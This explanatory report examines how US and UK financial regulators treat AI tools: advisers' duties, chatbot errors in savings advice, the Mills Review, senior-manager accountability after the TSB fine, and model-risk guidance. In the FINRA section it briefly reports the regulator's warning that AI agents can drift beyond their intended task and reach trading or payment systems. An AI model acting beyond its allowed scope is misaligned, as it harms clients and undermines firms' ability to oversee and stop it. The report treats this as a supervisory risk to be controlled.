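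By then one of its modellers, Jian Wu, had allegedly taken advantage of it. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu secretly altered at least 14 models, beginning in November 2021, so that they largely copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. He told the firm the forecasts were original and collected millions of dollars in performance pay. The changes led Two Sigma to make trades it hadn't intended and cost some clients at least $165 million.

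Two Sigma repaid the $165 million. In January 2025 it also agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, which included failures to address the known weakness and to supervise Wu. In September 2025 the SEC sued Wu, and federal prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. Each count carries up to 20 years in prison, according to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025). The charges remain allegations, as the Department of Justice's *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (2025) states. The West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* described Wu as on the run.

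Two Sigma paid even though its own employee had deceived it, because it had known about the weakness for more than four years. Firms that use language models have a similar weakness if too many people can edit the prompt. Adding one sentence to the prompt removed the racial gap in GPT-4 Turbo's mortgage approvals, so an employee who can edit an investment tool's prompt can presumably change its advice without changing the model.

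In both cases, the SEC had evidence of poor controls and of people who knew about a problem and did not fix it. Neither case shows what the SEC would do about a firm that tested its tool properly, found nothing wrong and still gave clients bad advice.

### What advisers and brokers owe their clients

American law holds investment advisers and brokers to different standards. Advisers have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' best interests and disclose all material facts to them. Brokers are paid for transactions. When they recommend an investment to a retail customer, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires them to have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in that customer's best interest. For most other customers, the older suitability rule requires a recommendation to fit the customer's circumstances, such as age, finances, time horizon and risk tolerance.

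Brokers also have to supervise their staff and systems. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees brokers under the SEC's supervision, said in *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) that its rules are technologically neutral. They apply to a language model as they would to any other tool, whether the firm built it, bought it or found it embedded in a product it already used. A chatbot's messages to the public must meet the same standards as an employee's.

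FINRA expects firms to evaluate a tool before they deploy it. If a firm uses generative AI to supervise its staff, for instance by reviewing their emails, its procedures should also cover the model's reliability and accuracy. FINRA's notice creates no new requirements, and it doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how many errors a firm may tolerate.

Suppose a client is 63, plans to retire in two years and describes her attitude to risk as "aggressive". The firm's tool recommends putting 85% of her savings in shares, and an employee forwards the recommendation. Shares then fall by 30%, which reduces her savings by about a quarter. The firm can't defend itself by saying that the model made the recommendation, or that a supplier made the model. The dispute would be over whether the firm had a reasonable basis for the recommendation, given her age and plans. If it didn't, she could seek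 compensation, usually through FINRA arbitration if the firm is a broker. The firm might then try to recover the money from its supplier.

FINRA's annual report, published on December 7, 2026, was more specific about AI agents than before (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A quarter of member firms had told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warned that agents can drift beyond their intended task and compound hallucinated errors, and that their work may be hard to audit. It suggested that firms log agents' activity in detail, make clear who has the authority to shut them down, and keep them out of systems that trade, make payments or modify accounts.

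These are suggested practices, not rules. A firm could follow all of them and its agent could still recommend that the client in the example put 85% in shares, because the error is in the advice and a person would place the trade.

Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reported that few advisory firms had clear policies on human oversight of AI. Firms without such policies risk a penalty even if their tools never make a serious mistake, because the SEC treated inadequate procedures as a violation in itself when it penalised AXA Rosenberg's affiliate.

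### The rule the SEC dropped

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in the use of predictive analytics, such as when a tool steers customers towards funds that earn the firm higher fees. Under existing law, an adviser can often address a conflict by disclosing it and obtaining the client's informed consent. The proposal would have required advisers and brokers to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect whenever technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's.

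Supporters of the SEC's proposal argued that disclosure does little when software can adapt its persuasion to each customer and the firm may not know what the software has learned. Opponents replied that advisers and brokers already had duties of loyalty, and that the proposal defined the technology so broadly that it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

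The withdrawal removed a possible safeguard against tools that favour the firm. It mattered less for tools that are merely wrong, because the proposal would not have addressed them directly. It did not change the fiduciary duty or Regulation Best Interest.

The SEC's cases about AI advice have so far concerned false claims about AI. In *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, Romero (2026) reports a lawsuit over a supposed crypto trading platform whose operators allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors. They advertised AI-generated trading signals that, according to the SEC, never existed. The case concerns alleged fraud rather than a real model's mistakes, so it offers little guidance on who is liable for such mistakes.

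The lack of cases doesn't prove that firms' tools work well. The SEC brought only 348 enforcement actions of any kind in the year to September 2026, continuing a decline, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Bad advice is also hard to recognise from outside the firm, and the client in the example would probably blame the market.

### What happens when savers ask a chatbot

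Many savers never consult an adviser. In November 2025 the British consumer group Which? published a test of six AI tools, using 40 questions on subjects such as money, law and travel. Perplexity scored highest, at 71%, while ChatGPT scored 64% and Meta AI came last with 55%.

One question, about how to invest an annual ISA allowance, deliberately gave the allowance as £25,000 instead of £20,000. An ISA is a British account in which savings grow free of tax. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot answered without correcting the figure, so a saver who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules. A human adviser would almost certainly have noticed the mistake, because the allowance is one of the best-known numbers in British personal finance.

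The tools have improved since then, and 40 questions across several subjects can't give a precise error rate for investment advice. The ISA question is still useful because people who ask for help often start from a false belief. Benchmarks such as FinanceBench use well-formed questions, so they don't test how tools respond to such beliefs.

Advice can also be factually correct and still ignore most of what the saver has said. Ross and Lo (2026) tested for this in *One Size Fits None* with 1,000 invented clients. They varied details such as age, income, savings, investment horizon and risk tolerance largely independently to separate the effect of each. Four OpenAI models then built a portfolio for every client from the same 20 products.

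For each type of asset, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the language model's allocation from the client's details. This shows how much each detail counted. If the shares of importance are s₁, s₂ and so on, adding up to 1, the concentration is

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k²

It equals 1 if a single detail determines everything and 1/k if all k details count equally, so five equally important details give 0.2. If one of the five has 88% of the importance and the other four have 3% each, the result is 0.88² + 4 × 0.03² ≈ 0.78.

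GPT-4o's allocation to shares scored 0.780, about as lopsided as that example. The statistical model explained 88% of the variation in this allocation, so it approximated GPT-4o's behavior well. Across most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the weight and income hardly mattered, so aggressive clients got shares and conservative ones got bonds. Ross and Lo call this "heuristic collapse". GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, spread the weight more evenly.

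They also tested whether web search helped. In the table below, a lower concentration means a more diversified portfolio. Similarity compares the portfolios of different clients and would be 1 if they were all identical.

| Model | Concentration, no search | Concentration, search | Similarity, no search | Similarity, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
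| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Search made all four models diversify more, but the three GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios. Ross and Lo suspect that searching draws the models towards the same currently popular products.

Two AI judges compared GPT-5.4's written explanations for 100 clients, with and without search. They rated the search version more specific in 72% of comparisons and more relevant to the client's profile in 37%, with most of the remaining relevance comparisons tied. A saver who read only the explanation would probably think that search had made the advice more personal, even though the portfolio had moved closer to everyone else's.

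Relying on risk tolerance has some support in economic theory, but an investor's other circumstances matter too. In economist Robert Merton's classic model, the share of wealth to hold in stocks is (μ − r) / (γσ²), where μ − r is the extra return expected from stocks, σ is their volatility and γ is the investor's aversion to risk. Age and income don't appear in the formula, but the basic version leaves out wages and upcoming expenses, and ticking "aggressive" on a form is a crude measure of γ. Someone who ticks it but needs the money for a house deposit next year should not have most of it in shares. American suitability rules require a broker to consider such circumstances as well as risk tolerance.

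The study used only OpenAI models and had no correct portfolios to compare against, so it doesn't show that real savers would lose money. But nobody could find the fault it identified by reading one recommendation at a time. A firm could find it with a variant of the paired test for race, by submitting the same client profile twice and changing only the client's age from 30 to 60, or the time until the money is needed from two years to twenty. If the portfolio barely changes, the tool isn't taking that fact into account. A saver could run the same test in a few minutes but has no particular reason to think of it.

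### Why there may be nobody to complain to

If an authorised British adviser recommended breaking the ISA limit, the client could complain to the adviser and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use and can order compensation. If the adviser had gone bankrupt, an industry-funded scheme might pay. These protections depend on the adviser having permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to give investment advice. The line between activities that need this permission and those that don't is called the regulatory perimeter.

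General-purpose chatbots operate outside the regulation that covers authorised firms, so a saver who relies on one cannot turn to the ombudsman or the compensation scheme. If her bank's app used the same model to recommend an investment to her, the bank would be the authorised firm behind the advice, even if the wording were identical.

That leaves a claim against the developer, whose terms of use are written to prevent one. In 2025 OpenAI's terms told users not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice. The version for American users limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year and lost $10,000 could recover at most $240. British courts don't enforce unfair terms against consumers, so they might not enforce a limit like this. The saver would still have to show that the developer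 took too little care, and that she was entitled to rely on the answer despite the warning.

In the United States, it is unclear whether a chatbot's developer counts as an investment adviser, and no court seems to have decided the question. An investment adviser is, roughly, anyone paid to advise others about securities, with an exception for publishers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that this exception covers newsletters offering impersonal commentary. A chatbot that recommends a fund after asking about someone's age and debts is giving personal advice, but its developer would argue that it sells a general tool and isn't in the business of giving investment advice.

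### Whether to move the perimeter

The FCA considered the question in the Mills Review, a broader review of AI in retail finance led by its executive director Sheldon Mills. The first of its seven recommendations is to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter", according to the FCA's summary, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). The review did not recommend extending the perimeter now. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), it found the current approach broadly sound and called for a closer look at general-purpose language models within three to six months, which means by early January 2027.

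Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* adds that the follow-up should examine how people use these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt.

The best argument for an extension is that many people already treat chatbots as advisers. CMS's *The Mills Review* notes a potential gap between what customers expect and what the rules provide. People who assume they are protected have little reason to check an answer. The FCA's research found that one in five British adults is open to letting AI make decisions for them, and redress is one of consumers' central concerns, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026).

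Extending the perimeter would also put the duty on the company best placed to fix mistakes. A developer can correct the ISA error once for millions of users, who could not have corrected it themselves. The change would also end the odd competitive advantage that developers currently have over authorised firms, because they can offer similar help without authorisation and so avoid the costs of compliance and complaints.

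The main argument against requiring authorisation for every personalised answer is that developers might well stop their chatbots from discussing money at all, and savers could lose something useful. Most people who ask a chatbot about their pension can't afford a human adviser or don't have enough money to interest one. Imperfect answers could easily be better than none for someone who would otherwise leave everything in a current account. The FCA expects AI to help close gaps in access to advice.

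Drawing the new line would also be difficult. A user can go from asking for information ("What is an index fund?") to asking for advice ("Which index fund should I buy with £20,000 at my age?") in two messages. Some models are free to download and run on a person's own computer, and there may be no company for the FCA to authorise in those cases.

PwC reports that the review suggests considering new FCA powers under the Designated Activities Regime, which allows rules for a particular activity without requiring everyone who carries it out to become an authorised firm. The FCA could use such powers to require developers to test their chatbots on basic facts such as tax allowances, tell users plainly that they have no access to the ombudsman, and handle complaints. For now, this seems better than either full authorisation or no regulation, because it would deal with the errors that are easiest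 to prevent and leave the chatbots available. However, savers who had already lost money would get nothing unless the rules also provided for compensation.

How far regulation should go depends on how much harm chatbots are doing, and there is little evidence on that. The Which? test and the work by Ross and Lo assessed chatbots' answers but didn't measure users' losses. The FCA commissioned a survey of more than 5,000 consumers for the review, but people can't report bad advice if they don't know they received it. The most useful records are the conversations, which the developers hold.

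## Personal accountability of senior managers in the United Kingdom

When a regulator fines a bank over a faulty tool, the shareholders pay, and the executive who approved the tool may lose nothing. The United Kingdom tries to change that with the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally answerable for defined areas of a financial firm. Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for their banks' failures. It has covered banks since 2016 and most other authorised firms since 2019.

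No regulator appears to have penalised a manager under the regime because of a language model. The closest precedent is a 2023 fine over an ordinary IT project that a bank had outsourced.

### How the regime works

Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and large insurers, while the FCA supervises how firms treat their customers and behave in markets.

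1. Functions. The rules list senior management functions, each with a code, such as chief executive (SMF1) and chief risk officer (SMF4). A regulator has to approve a person before they take on one of these functions.
2. Statement of responsibilities. Every senior manager has a document that sets out which parts of the business they are responsible for. Banks also keep a map of how the statements fit together, which should reveal any area without an owner.
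3. Reasonable steps. Managers must take reasonable steps to prevent regulatory breaches in their area, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains. They can delegate the work, but they have to pick someone suitable and check on them.
4. Enforcement. A regulator can fine managers, censure them publicly or ban them from the industry. The firm may not pay the fine for them.

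To hold a manager responsible for something the firm did, the regulator has to prove that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach occurred;
- the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

Parliament originally wanted managers to prove they had acted reasonably, but dropped this requirement before it took effect. The FCA has said it asks what a competent person in the same role would have done at the time, without hindsight. The regulators can also rely on their conduct rules, one of which requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to make sure their part of the business complies.

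Requiring a breach by the firm limits the regime. A bank is allowed to make a bad loan, so if a tool contributes to one default and the bank's controls were otherwise sound, there may be no breach for any manager to answer for.

The government and the regulators are making the regime less burdensome. Katten's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026) reports that the FCA confirmed a package of reforms on 22 April 2026. The government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* describes the aim as giving firms more flexibility while keeping "strong accountability standards" in place.

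### The TSB fine

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' data to a new IT platform. *PRA fines former TSB CIO under SMCR rules over IT failures* (Jones, 2023) reports that the data arrived intact but the platform broke down. The failures affected 5.2 million customers, some of whom waited more than six months for normal service, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress.

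The PRA and the FCA fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022. Four months later, the Bank of England announced that the PRA had fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. The fine would have been £116,600, but Abarca received a 30% discount for settling (Scottish Financial Review, *Former TSB boss fined £81,000 over IT meltdown*, 2023).

The regime made it easy to identify the person responsible. Abarca held SMF18, a function for executives with overall responsibility for an area that no other function covers. He was responsible for TSB's compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules and for its relationship with the sister company that built and ran the platform. The PRA found that he had broken Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which, according to Norton Rose Fulbright, requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their business complies with regulatory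 requirements.

The PRA mainly criticised Abarca because he "failed to ensure that TSB had itself obtained sufficient assurance" from the supplier before going ahead (City AM, *TSB Bank's ex-chief information officer fined more than £80,000 over IT debacle*). The supplier had confirmed in writing that it was ready, but this depended partly on similar promises from its own subcontractors. The PRA also found that TSB should have reassessed the supplier's abilities as the project went on.

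A bank that buys a language-model tool is in much the same position. The supplier says the tool is accurate, relying partly on the model developer's claims about the model. Most British firms rely mainly on suppliers' assurances about such systems, but after the TSB case their managers can't safely assume a supplier's letter is enough.

A language model makes the manager's task harder than it was at TSB in two ways. The failure of TSB's platform was obvious because it affected millions of customers, whereas a loan memo with an outdated figure looks like any other loan memo. The manager at TSB could also have insisted on more evidence before the launch date, but a rented model may change several times a year without a launch date, so the manager has to keep deciding whether the evidence is still good enough.

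The fine was small, about a sixth of one percent of what the bank paid. A public finding that they failed at their job probably deters most executives more than a fine of that size.

### The Consumer Duty

The Senior Managers Regime only works if firms have rules to follow. The broadest of these rules for retail customers is the Consumer Duty, which the FCA introduced in July 2023. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for these customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. TLT's *How is the FCA planning to regulate AI* describes this as a more proactive role than firms had before.

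The Duty doesn't guarantee any individual customer a good outcome, and a lender may still refuse people who are unlikely to repay. But in case B, where the tool retrieved the default of someone with the same name, the harm was easy to foresee because many people share names. Matching dates of birth is an obvious precaution. If the bank never did this, the FCA could argue that the bank breached the Duty, and then ask which senior manager was responsible for consumer lending.

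Firms must also monitor their customers' outcomes, including whether some groups do worse than others. Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that vulnerable customers should get outcomes as good as everyone else's, and that quality checks should pick up the risk of unintended harm from AI. The Equality Act 2010 also bans indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact, so British lenders remain exposed to a type of claim that the CFPB has tried to end in the United States. Most firms that answered the Cambridge survey's question about monitoring AI for bias don't do it, and a British retail lender in that position would struggle to show that it was meeting the Duty.

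Firms must reflect the Duty in their "strategies, governance and leadership", as Browne Jacobson puts it, so a board can't leave it to the compliance department. Customers can't sue a firm for breaching the Duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

Case A falls outside the Duty. The borrower is a company, it received the loan it wanted, and the bank bore the loss. The responsible manager would instead have to answer under the rules on risk management and outsourcing.

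### What the Mills Review found

The Mills Review, published in July 2026, examined whether this system is adequate for AI. It concluded that the overall framework "remains sound" and was "designed to flex across changing business models", according to Stephenson Harwood's *Agentic finance the FCA and a brave new world*. No respondent argued that the accountability model of the Senior Managers Regime should change.

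The Review's confidence in the regime depends on how much the people in a firm still do. It describes five levels of AI autonomy, which Manchanda and Lovegrove relate to the Consumer Duty in *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*. At the three lower levels, a person uses AI as a tool (the operator), works with it (the collaborator) or is consulted by it (the consultant). Skadden reports that the Review considers the regime robust at these levels. The Review expects strain beyond them, once decisions are spread across several systems and no person makes any of them.

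It is harder to hold a senior manager accountable when AI handles a loan from start to finish. One system might collect the documents, another assess the risk and a third set the price, with each relying on the previous one's output. If the loan turns out to be unfair, the head of lending is still formally responsible, but it is hard to say what that person should have done differently at the time, because no employee had a chance to intervene.

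The October 2026 survey found that few British firms are close to that point. In both case A and case B, an employee signs off the decision, so both cases fall in the part of the range that poses little difficulty, according to the Review.

Dependence on suppliers can make it hard for a manager to know which steps are reasonable, even when a system has no autonomy. Abarca was fined over such a system because the bank knew too little about its supplier. Mills recognised this difficulty in a speech in January 2026. *FCA long term AI review* (2026), a post on the insurance pricing blog Burning Cost, reports that he asked what "reasonable steps" means when a firm's model contains components that the firm didn't build, and said that existing rules assume models rarely change and behave predictably.

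### What it recommended

The Review recommended that the FCA track how far firms move towards autonomy and clarify how the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty apply as they do so. Firms would have to demonstrate good outcomes through continuous monitoring instead of one-off tests. This makes sense for language models because a racial gap like the one Bowen and colleagues measured can change within months, and a lender that tested only once would miss the change.

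On fraud, the Mills Review calls for firms to keep "meaningful human control where decisions affect fairness, accountability or customer harm", according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. For example, a bank could let AI flag a suspicious payment but have an employee decide whether to freeze the customer's account.

The Review did not recommend a new senior manager function for AI. The Bank of England's *DP5/22*, a 2022 discussion paper on AI, had already opened a debate on whether existing rules were enough. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* lists the options the regulators considered: a prescribed responsibility for AI, an addition to existing managers' statements of responsibilities, or guidance on what "reasonable steps" means for AI.

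A single AI manager would give the regulators one person to contact, and firms may need help assigning responsibility this clearly. GLACIS (2026), a guide by a company that sells AI compliance tools, cites the regulators' 2024 survey, in which 84% of firms had an individual accountable for their approach to AI. But most firms also reported three or more accountable people or bodies. The document store may go unchecked if each of three people thinks another is checking it.

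An AI manager, however, would probably know less about lending than the head of lending. In case A, the manager needs to know that interest cover changes from year to year and that a loan decision needs the latest figure. The head of lending might also stop worrying about the tool once somebody else was responsible for it. The Review was probably right to leave responsibility with the managers who use the results, as long as each firm records who looks after the parts those managers share.

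### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

The FCA published its promised examples on 19 October 2026. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on its supervision of firms, its discussions with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems with the regulator's help. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, identifies three subjects: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The FCA's publication is meant to help firms apply existing rules and adds no new ones.

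The FCA found that oversight was lagging behind the use of AI. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, summarises the problems as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The FCA also warned about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). All of these problems resemble those in the TSB decision.

Unclear accountability often begins with how a firm buys a tool. The technology department may sign the contract, the risk department may approve the tool after a test, and the lending department may then use it for something the test did not cover. No one is then accountable for the result, even though each department has done its job.

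The examples aren't rules, but they can still affect a manager's position. Managers are judged against what a competent person would have done at the time, and a competent person reads what the regulator publishes. Before October 2026, a manager might have argued that the danger of relying on an AI supplier was not widely understood, but that argument is now much weaker.

Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect enforcement action over failings that the FCA detected at more than 200 firms, though lawyers who advise on enforcement have some interest in predicting it. LawFuel's briefing also predicts closer supervision and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the FCA's examples.

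In November the FCA addressed AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that when a regulated firm uses agentic AI, its obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. The FCA also said that AI could blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity, which matters for savers who ask general-purpose chatbots for advice.

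### Do managers know what is expected of them?

In early 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the financial regulators, recommended that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, including on accountability under the senior managers regime for harm caused by AI. In June 2026 the law firm Ropes & Gray called the FCA's response "incremental".

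David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that the October publication shed little light on what the regulator expects. The title of Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, refers to an accountability gap for senior management. A manager who faces a personal fine wants to know in advance how much testing is enough, how well they must understand the model, and when they may rely on a supplier.

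The trade body TheCityUK, in its submission *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, asked for targeted clarity on cases with complex supply chains and unregulated technology providers. Some of its members wanted non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others wanted further clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

The regulators answer that detailed rules would soon be out of date. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* reports that the FCA told the Treasury Committee it would keep its technology-neutral approach, based on principles and outcomes. When the Mills Review came out, the FCA again said that this approach had been critical to keeping pace with rapid change.

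The FCA is clearly right not to set numerical standards. Scores on FinanceBench have risen so much since 2023 that any minimum set then would now be too low to be useful. A rule about one technique, such as how to split documents into passages, would be just as outdated.

The critics mostly want guidance and examples, which need not date so quickly. Checking that an analysis used the latest accounts was good advice before language models existed, and it will still be good advice for later tools. The same is true of recording which document an answer came from and retesting a tool after its supplier changes the model. The FCA could publish a dozen worked cases like these without tying its guidance to any particular technology.

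A better objection to detailed examples is that managers may treat them as a complete list. A head of lending who has checked every item may feel safe and stop looking for other problems. The open-ended duty at least gives managers a reason to think about what could go wrong in their own business. Even so, a regulator that intends to punish unreasonable conduct should give examples of it in advance.

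### What the manager in case A would have to show

In case A, the bank made a bad loan because its tool took a figure from an old filing. The PRA or the FCA would start with the senior managers' statements of responsibilities, and might well find more than one manager with relevant responsibilities.

| What went wrong | Who might be responsible | What would help that person |
|---|---|---|
| The old filing stayed in the document store | The executive in charge of technology or operations | A procedure for replacing filings, and records showing that staff followed it |
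| The tool did not filter by date | The executive who managed the supplier | The bank's own tests, using figures that change from year to year |
| The analyst did not notice the date | The head of business lending | Clear instructions, enough time for checks, and results from planted errors |

None of these managers would have to understand the model's mathematics, because the error lay in the documents and the search, which the bank could inspect. This somewhat weakens Rundle's complaint, at least for this kind of failure. A manager could have worked out most of the right-hand column from the TSB decision and ordinary lending practice.

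WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (April 2026) lists "outdated" data among the sources of enforcement risk and reports that the FCA sees data quality as a core conduct risk rather than a technical issue. It adds that accountability stays with senior managers even when the firm outsources the system, so the head of lending could not simply blame the IT department or the supplier.

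How much checking counts as reasonable is harder to say, but a little arithmetic helps. Assume that the tool uses an outdated filing in 4% of loan files, and that the bank compares ten files a month with the latest accounts. The chance of finding at least one error in a given month is

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%.

Over six months, or 60 files, the chance of finding at least one error rises to 1 − 0.96⁶⁰ ≈ 91%. At five minutes a file, the checks take less than an hour a month. If the bad loan went through in the second month, before the checks had found anything, the head of lending could still show a sensible plan that hadn't had time to work. A head of lending who had ordered no checks would have to explain why, given how little time they take.

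What managers knew would matter even more. If an analyst had reported outdated figures in March and the bank used the same tool to make the loan in June, managers would find it very hard to defend doing nothing in between. Known but neglected weaknesses also caused most of the damage in the AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma cases in the United States.

If the model were biased against a group, the head of consumer lending would be in a much less certain position. A paired test costs little to run, but there is no agreed number of applications to test or agreed gap that is too large, and it is not obvious what to do when the developer changes the model without telling anyone. The Treasury Committee's request for practical guidance is well justified here, because a conscientious manager could do a good deal of work and still not know whether it was enough.

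The manager in case A might never have to show any of this. A single default among hundreds of loans would rarely lead a regulator to investigate, and it might not amount to a breach by the bank. That would change if the same old filings had affected dozens of loans, or if the bank had relied on the tool for a year without checking it. The regulator could then say that the bank's risk controls had failed, and it could identify whom to question from the bank's own map of responsibilities.

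## How US bank supervisors treat generative AI

The United States has no equivalent of the Senior Managers Regime. Federal banking agencies can fine or ban bankers who took part in unsafe practices, but a bank doesn't have to record in advance which executive answers for which area. American supervisors have instead concentrated on the bank's process.

For fifteen years, supervisors' main guidance was SR 11-7, which covered model risk management, a bank's process for testing, approving, monitoring and challenging its quantitative models. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced it with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a separate framework for those tools. No federal banking agency appears to have publicly penalised a bank over a language model's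 answers, so nobody knows yet how these documents will apply in a dispute.

### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, with scorecards and similar software in mind. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. They said a model can do harm if it contains an error or if staff use a sound model for the wrong purpose.

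The agencies expected four things of a bank:

- Sound development. The builders state the model's purpose, document its assumptions, choose suitable data and test it before use.
- Independent validation. People who didn't build the model examine the theory behind it, monitor its performance and compare its predictions with what happened. The bank reviews each model at least once a year.
- Effective challenge. The model's critics need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.
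- Oversight. The board and senior management set the policy, the bank keeps an inventory of its models, and internal auditors check that staff follow the rules.

Standing is the easiest condition for banks to neglect. An AXA Rosenberg employee had the expertise to find the error in the firm's model, but the co-founder had the authority to delay the repair.

SR 11-7 became a template partly because it was general enough to cover both mortgage scorecards and trading models. It also divided the work so that someone was responsible for most failures. If a model used bad data, its builders had to explain why, and if nobody had noticed, its validators had to explain that. A bank was still responsible for a model it bought from a supplier. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority issued similar principles for banks in 2023, and the inventory and yearly tests that Massachusetts required of Earnest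 follow a similar pattern.

### The April 2026 replacement

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued the new *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) in 2026. It keeps much of the substance of the earlier guidance. Banks still generally validate a model before its first use, and the agencies describe effective challenge in nearly the same terms. A bank that buys a model should still have someone validate it, even if the supplier keeps the code and data secret.

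Other parts of the guidance are weaker. It no longer calls for yearly reviews, and their timing now depends on the model. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They recommend "well-defined accountability" but no longer describe what the board of directors should do. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

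The definition of a model is also narrower. It now covers only "complex" quantitative methods and no longer mentions mathematical theory. The agencies explicitly exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and software that only follows fixed rules.

The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This is a limited change, because supervisory guidance was never law. Under a rule that predates SR 26-2, the OCC does not take enforcement action over "non-compliance" with guidance, and its examiners do not formally criticise a bank for it. Its examiners may still cite guidance as an example of safe and sound conduct. According to a footnote in SR 26-2, the agencies may still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

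The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI in another footnote, on the grounds that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They leave the bank to decide what is appropriate for any tool the guidance doesn't cover, saying that its own risk management and "governance practices should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls".

Novelty is a weak reason for the exclusion, because testing a model before use and having an independent expert criticise it are no less sensible for a language model than for other models. Novelty would justify revising the guidance often or avoiding technical detail, but the principles in SR 26-2 contain hardly any.

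In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. It is unclear whether they have done so. A request for information only collects views, so it would not fill the gap by itself.

### Why a tool that writes text is an awkward "model"

The agencies had better reasons than novelty available. A scorecard produces an estimate, such as a 3% chance of default, and the bank can later check it. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans with that estimate. It should see about 30 defaults, with a standard deviation of

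√(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 5.4.

If 50 borrowers default, the result is 3.7 standard deviations too high, and something is wrong with the scorecard or the economy has changed. (Defaults tend to come together in a recession, so the real test has to be more forgiving.)

A language model that drafts a loan memo does not give the validators such a number. The probabilities it calculates are for the next word, which no bank needs to estimate. If 39 of the memo's 40 statements of fact are right, it is 97.5% accurate, but in case A the wrong statement was the interest expense that decided the loan.

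Other validation steps are also hard to apply to language models. Validators can hardly examine the theory behind a third-party model when its developer discloses so little, and an update can outdate their work. They also test a model against its purpose, but a bank may use the same chatbot to summarise leases and assess borrowers.

Testing is still needed despite these problems, but it calls for different methods. SR 26-2 acknowledges that comparing one model with another can be more practical than examining a model's theory. FinanceBench shows that experts can grade written answers, and a paired test can measure the effect of race without knowledge of the model's internals.

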